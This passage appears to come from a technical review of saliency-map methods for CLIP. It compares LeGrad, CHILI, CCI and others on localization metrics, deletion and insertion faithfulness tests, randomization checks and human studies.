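|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Bousselham and colleagues | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.4 |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |

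Mean average precision depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, while mIoU also depends on the cut-off that turns the map into a mask. The maps in the first two papers ranked the pixels almost equally well, so the cut-off is the most likely reason for the low mIoU of 40.26.

Bousselham and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and keep everything above 0.5. Suppose one patch of sky has a value of 1.0, the 49 patches that show the heron have 0.4, and the other 146 have 0.1. The 0.5 cut-off keeps only the sky patch. The map's average is 0.18, so a cut-off at the average, which Helbling and colleagues use, would also keep the heron.

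The reported scores fit this explanation. If objects filled 30% of the images, and the masks covered a tenth of each object and no background, pixel accuracy would be 73% and mIoU would be 41%. These are almost exactly the values in the second row, so the masks were probably far too small.

The 2.64-point difference between the other two papers could have several causes. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract an average map over all ImageNet classes. Kazmierczak and colleagues don't mention this step in their definition of the map, and they don't state the encoder's size or the cut-off.

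LeGrad's advantage over the token decomposition map therefore depends heavily on the measure. It is 18.4 points in mIoU, 4.5 in pixel accuracy and only about 1.1 in mAP. The mIoU gap still matters to people viewing the maps, because heatmap displays often rescale values in the same way, so one very bright patch can make the rest of the map look empty. But a different colour scale would fix much of that without changing the method.

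### CHILI's advantage from masks

The comparison between CHILI and the unsplit token decomposition map is more reliable because Kazmierczak and colleagues evaluated both. CHILI improved pixel accuracy by 2.01 points, mIoU by 3.08 and mAP by 1.97.

The paper's text mislabels two larger gains. It reports an improvement of 8.5 mIoU over Grad-CAM, but in the paper's table 8.5 is the difference in pixel accuracy, and the difference in mIoU is 15.72. It also reports an improvement of 19.6 mAP over rollout, but 19.6 is the difference in mIoU, and the difference in mAP is 10.39.

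Unlike the other CLIP maps, CHILI is partly supervised, because it uses outlines of concepts in the training images to set the weight of each attention head. The fairest comparison would give the same outlines to a competitor, for example by using them to learn a weight for each head and layer in LeGrad. Some of the 3.08 points may also come from CHILI's median filter, which smooths the map without using outlines, but Kazmierczak and colleagues report no score for the filter alone.

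CHILI's gain is smaller for parts of objects, which are closer to what a concept bottleneck model needs:

| Map for object parts | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token decomposition map | 70.86 | 46.17 | 87.65 |
| CHILI | 71.76 | 47.74 | 88.38 |

CHILI's mIoU of 47.74 is little better than the 47.5 that an empty mask would score if a beak filled 5% of the image. Its pixel accuracy is 71.76%, so it misclassifies more than a quarter of the image, presumably by marking much more than the part.

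CHILI scored 1.56 mIoU points higher than LeGrad on whole objects, but the two scores come from different papers, and the token decomposition map's score differed by almost 17 points between those papers. The lead therefore isn't good evidence that CHILI locates concepts better. Bilgiç and colleagues tested both methods on object parts in a single experiment, where LeGrad scored 48.3 and CHILI 43.4.

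### Images with more than one label

OpenImages V7 is a harder test because its labels are much more varied. Bousselham and colleagues used 36,702 images with 5,827 different labels and made a map for every labelled object present in each image. People had marked single points as lying on or off an object, so the score is an IoU calculated over points instead of pixels.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
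|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| Rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 |
| Token decomposition map | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

LeGrad scores much higher than the other methods, even though the researchers searched for the layer that gave Grad-CAM its best result. On SigLIP, LeGrad scored 25.40, while Grad-CAM, the next best, scored 6.97.

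These differences probably exaggerate how much better LeGrad ranks the image regions. The test uses the same cut-off of 0.5 as the ImageNet experiment, and raw attention's score of 0.94 is what we would expect if its masks covered almost nothing. Bousselham and colleagues report no OpenImages score that avoids the cut-off. The results do show that LeGrad's maps are usable with a fixed cut-off, while the other methods' maps would need some adjustment first.

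Scenes with several objects also test whether a map distinguishes one phrase from another. Helbling and colleagues used 1,449 images from Pascal VOC and gave each patch the concept with the highest value, so they needed no cut-off. ConceptAttention scored an mIoU of 51.39, the token decomposition map 38.10, and Flux's ordinary attention between words and patches 27.04. DAAM, which makes maps from the attention of older diffusion models, scored 10.97.

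DAAM scored 64.56 on ImageNet-Segmentation, ten points above the token decomposition map. It was good at finding the main object but bad at distinguishing which object a word referred to. A test with one object per image would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for someone who wants to find a particular object among several, such as a heron beside a boat.

### Covering and revealing pixels

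Faithfulness tests change an image's pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them and measure how the model responds. A deletion test covers the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the model depended on them. An insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should rise quickly.

The area under the accuracy curve summarizes each test. Suppose that with one map, accuracy starts at 70% and falls to 30%, 10% and 0% as 30%, 60% and 90% of the image is covered. The average height of this curve is 25%. With a second map, accuracy might fall only to 60%, 40% and 10%, which gives an average of 47%. The first map would be better because a lower average is better in a deletion test.

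Bousselham and colleagues ran deletion tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, covering up to 90% of each one. They also ran the reverse test, covering the lowest-rated pixels first. In that test, a higher average is better. The table shows the results for maps of the correct class.

| Encoder | LeGrad, highest first | Token decomposition, highest first | LeGrad, lowest first | Token decomposition, lowest first |
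|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 13.97 | 14.26 | 52.27 | 52.81 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.23 | 16.12 | 54.48 | 54.42 |
| ViT-H/14 | 18.26 | 19.14 | 61.72 | 61.91 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 20.28 | 21.06 | 64.67 | 64.95 |

The largest difference between LeGrad and the token decomposition map is 0.89 points. For ViT-B/16, both were well ahead of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method (17.70 and 49.28) and Grad-CAM (22.86 and 45.26). LeGrad did better in all four tests that covered the highest-rated pixels first, and the token decomposition map did better in three of the four that covered the lowest-rated first. In their text, Bousselham and colleagues describe roughly the opposite, with the two methods comparable in the first kind of test and LeGrad slightly better in the second.

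The near tie is compatible with the gap of 18.4 mIoU points on ImageNet-Segmentation, because a deletion test uses only the order of the pixels. mAP also uses only this order, and the methods were nearly equal on it too. Both results suggest that the two maps rank the parts of an ImageNet photograph about equally well, despite their different calculations.

Agarwal and colleagues compared Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), which blocks attention to groups of patches, with a different set of methods. They changed about 0.5% of the pixels in each of 100 steps. The table gives the area under the curve for the top prediction on ImageNet, using maps for the correct class.

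| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI did best on both tests. Its lead in deletion was larger on COCO, where it scored 0.1056 and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.2670. The task there was to return the right image for a caption among the top five results. The ImageNet comparison doesn't include LeGrad, CHILI or the token decomposition map. Its scores also can't be compared directly with those of Bousselham and colleagues, because the set-up makes a large difference. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method scored 33.6% in the ImageNet comparison and 17.7% in the one by Bousselham and colleagues.

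CLIP Surgery almost tied with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but did clearly worse on deletion. Its maps therefore seem to highlight regions that are enough for CLIP to recognize an object, but they are less reliable at covering everything CLIP uses. For example, CLIP might be able to recognize a heron from either its neck or the reeds around it. If the map highlighted only the neck, revealing the neck would be enough for a correct answer, but CLIP could still recognize the heron from the reeds when the neck was covered.

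### What these tests can miss

Deletion tests share the main weakness of masking methods, since accuracy may fall because the altered image looks unnatural. Agarwal and colleagues criticize masking methods for depending on what replaces the hidden pixels, but their deletion test replaces pixels with random noise, so their evaluation of CCI has the same problem.

The shape of the covered region can also affect the result of a deletion test. CCI gives the same value to every patch in a group, so the test may cover a whole bird in one solid block. Another method's map may give the bird the same average value but scatter the highest values across it. Covering those scattered spots leaves enough of the bird visible for CLIP to recognize it. CCI's advantage could therefore come partly from its smooth regions. Averaging the other methods' maps over CCI's groups before the test would show how much.

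CCI also resembles the deletion test, since it removes groups of patches and measures the drop in the score. Measuring the quantity that matters is reasonable, but it gives CCI an advantage on that test over methods that use gradients. A different kind of test would provide stronger evidence.

Both papers' ImageNet tests measure accuracy instead of the CLIP score. If a bird's legs raise the scores for "heron" and "stork" equally, covering them may not change the predicted class, even though a map of the "heron" score should mark them. These tests therefore favor maps that show why one class scored higher than the others.

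A map can also do fairly well without responding to the class. Bousselham and colleagues tested saliency maps on a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, covering the lowest-rated pixels first. Rollout makes the same map for every class, yet it scored 53.10, well above Grad-CAM's 42.97 and not far below LeGrad's 56.43. Finding the main object is a large part of this test, as it is on ImageNet-Segmentation.

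Synthetic images avoid some of these problems. FunnyBirds is a dataset of computer-generated birds for testing explanations part by part, so researchers can remove a beak without leaving a grey hole in the image. Bousselham and colleagues tested the methods on a classifier trained for this dataset. One test compares a part's importance on the map with the drop in the score after removing that part. LeGrad scored 0.77, rollout 0.76, Chefer, Gur and Wolf's LRP method 0.74 and Grad-CAM 0.70. In a test of whether the map responds to the chosen class, LeGrad scored 0.97 and rollout 0.

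These results support LeGrad, but the methods score almost the same on the first test, and none of the methods expl

 a CLIP score in these tests. There is less evidence for CHILI's faithfulness than for LeGrad's, because Kazmierczak and colleagues report no deletion, insertion or part-removal test.

### Replacing the model's weights

A randomization check tests whether a map depends on what the model learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time starting from the output, and make the map again. If a map for "heron" still marks the bird once the weights are random, it probably reflects edges or colours in the photograph rather than anything the model learned.

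Neither Bousselham and colleagues nor Kazmierczak and colleagues report such a check. The "Sanity Check" section by Bousselham and colleagues contains the FunnyBirds experiment, although researchers also use that name for randomization tests.

CLIP would need two versions of the check, one for each encoder, because a map might depend on only one of them. Replacing only the text encoder's weights would not change the rollout or raw attention maps, because those methods never use the text.

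The result for CCI is harder to predict. Its maps consist of groups of similar patches, and an untrained encoder may still give similar vectors to patches of similar colour. The regions could therefore still outline the bird, and only the values assigned to them would have to change. Someone who judged the check by eye might conclude that the map had stayed the same.

Passing the check would be only a minimum requirement, because the raw patch-text similarity map and its reverse, RCLIP, should both pass even though they can't both explain the same score.

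### When the evidence lies outside the outline

The qualities conflict most clearly when CLIP recognizes an animal from its surroundings, as it did with the water ouzel. Suppose the bird fills 30 of 196 patches and the water fills 100, and that covering the bird lowers the score by 0.02 while covering the water lowers it by 0.06.

| Map | mIoU with the bird's outline | Drop in score when the marked region is covered |
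|---|---|---|
| Marks only the bird | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Marks only the water | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first map does better on the localization test, and the second does better on the deletion test. Only from the second could a reader tell that the model might fail when the bird stands on a rock.

This problem also occurs with real models. Bousselham and colleagues found that including more layers in LeGrad improved localization on OpenImages for all three encoders they tested. In their covering test, however, ViT-B/16 did best with fewer layers. Someone setting the number of layers for that model would have to choose between a more accurate outline and a more faithful map.

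How often the conflict occurs depends on how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues attributed only about 7% of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background, with similar shares for common and unusual habitats. This estimate depends on CCI's maps being correct, and it covers only wrong answers.

In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on a saliency map, they took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different backgrounds, producing 33,000 images. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some of the objects, but the large differences between classes suggest that CLIP relies on the usual background much more for some objects than for others. For classes where it relies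 heavily on the background, a high mIoU is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model.

The edited images could also provide a better test of the maps, because the objects would look natural, without noise or grey squares. If a new background changes CLIP's answer, a faithful map of the original image should mark more of the background than maps of images whose answer stays the same.

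### When an object-only map is the right one

CHILI's object map deliberately leaves out part of the evidence, so it can't fully explain an ordinary CLIP score. In the earlier example of a heron among reeds, 0.060 of the total score of 0.150 belonged to the context map, so a reader who saw only the object map would miss that 40%. Showing the two maps side by side would fix most of this, but would still leave out the artefact part and the remainder.

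The context map is irrelevant, however, to a classifier that uses only the object scores, like the concept bottleneck model that Kazmierczak and colleagues trained. The values on the object map add up to exactly the score that this classifier receives. CHILI can therefore produce a more object-centred map without hiding evidence, since it changes the score together with the map.

This argument works only if the map keeps whatever context remains in the object score. In the heron example, the reeds still contributed 0.024 to the object score. The classifier uses that contribution, so the map should show it, even though this lowers the overlap with the bird. Erasing the reeds from the map with a segmenter would raise the mIoU but make the explanation less faithful.

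The object map still needs testing, because earlier layers mix information between patches. Researchers could cover regions in the order of their rank on the map and measure the object score instead of the full CLIP score. If covering the water lowered the object score more than covering the bird did, the map would be misleading even as an explanation of the classifier it was designed for.

### Tests with people

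Scores for overlap and faithfulness don't show whether a map helps anyone. The studies with people measured several different things.

Giulivi and Boracchi report that people could guess an image's caption from its ConVis maps alone. This shows that the maps preserve much of what the image is about in a form that people can use. The test didn't measure whether people could predict what a model would do with the image, because a caption only describes the image's content. If participants also saw the concept name for each map, the names may have given them much of the answer. Testing a second group with only the names would show how much the locations helped.

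Bilgiç and colleagues only asked their 200 participants to guess which object a map was about. People need to be able to do this to use a map, but a neat outline from SAM 3 would also do well in such a test. The 23 people who compared word lists from CEDAR and a sparse autoencoder only said which they preferred. People may prefer an explanation because it matches what they would have said about the picture.

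Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to testing what people learn about the model. They found that Grad-CAM maps helped untrained people recognize the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same prediction. But this result concerns older convolutional networks, and deciding which model is better is easier than predicting when one will fail.

A direct test would have three groups of people study photographs with the model's answers, then predict its answers for new photographs shown without maps. While studying, the first group would see no maps, the second would see the correct maps, and the third would see maps that belong to other images. The third group would control for the possibility that a colourful display makes people look more carefully even when it contains no information.

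The choice of new photographs would determine what the test could detect. For a picture of a water ouzel on water, a person can predict the right answer without understanding the model. A water ouzel on grass is more informative, because people who had seen faithful maps of the water should predict that the model might fail, while people who had seen only the outline of the bird might expect it to succeed. The second group would then understand the model less well, even though their map had the better mIoU.

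Kazmierczak and colleagues claim that CHILI supports "more interpretable" saliency explanations, but they didn't test this with people. Their explanations combine five concept names with SHAP values and object maps, so they contain more information than a single heatmap. It is unclear whether people can use this information, especially since the object scores were only slightly better than chance at detecting whether a concept was present in bird images.

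A study of CHILI should separate the effects of the concept names and the maps. One group of participants could see only the five concepts and their SHAP values, a second could also see the unsplit maps, and a third could see CHILI's object maps instead of the unsplit ones. If all three groups predicted the classifier's output equally well, the benefit would come from the concept names. The unsplit maps would also need a classifier trained on the full CLIP scores, because each kind of map should explain the score its classifier uses.
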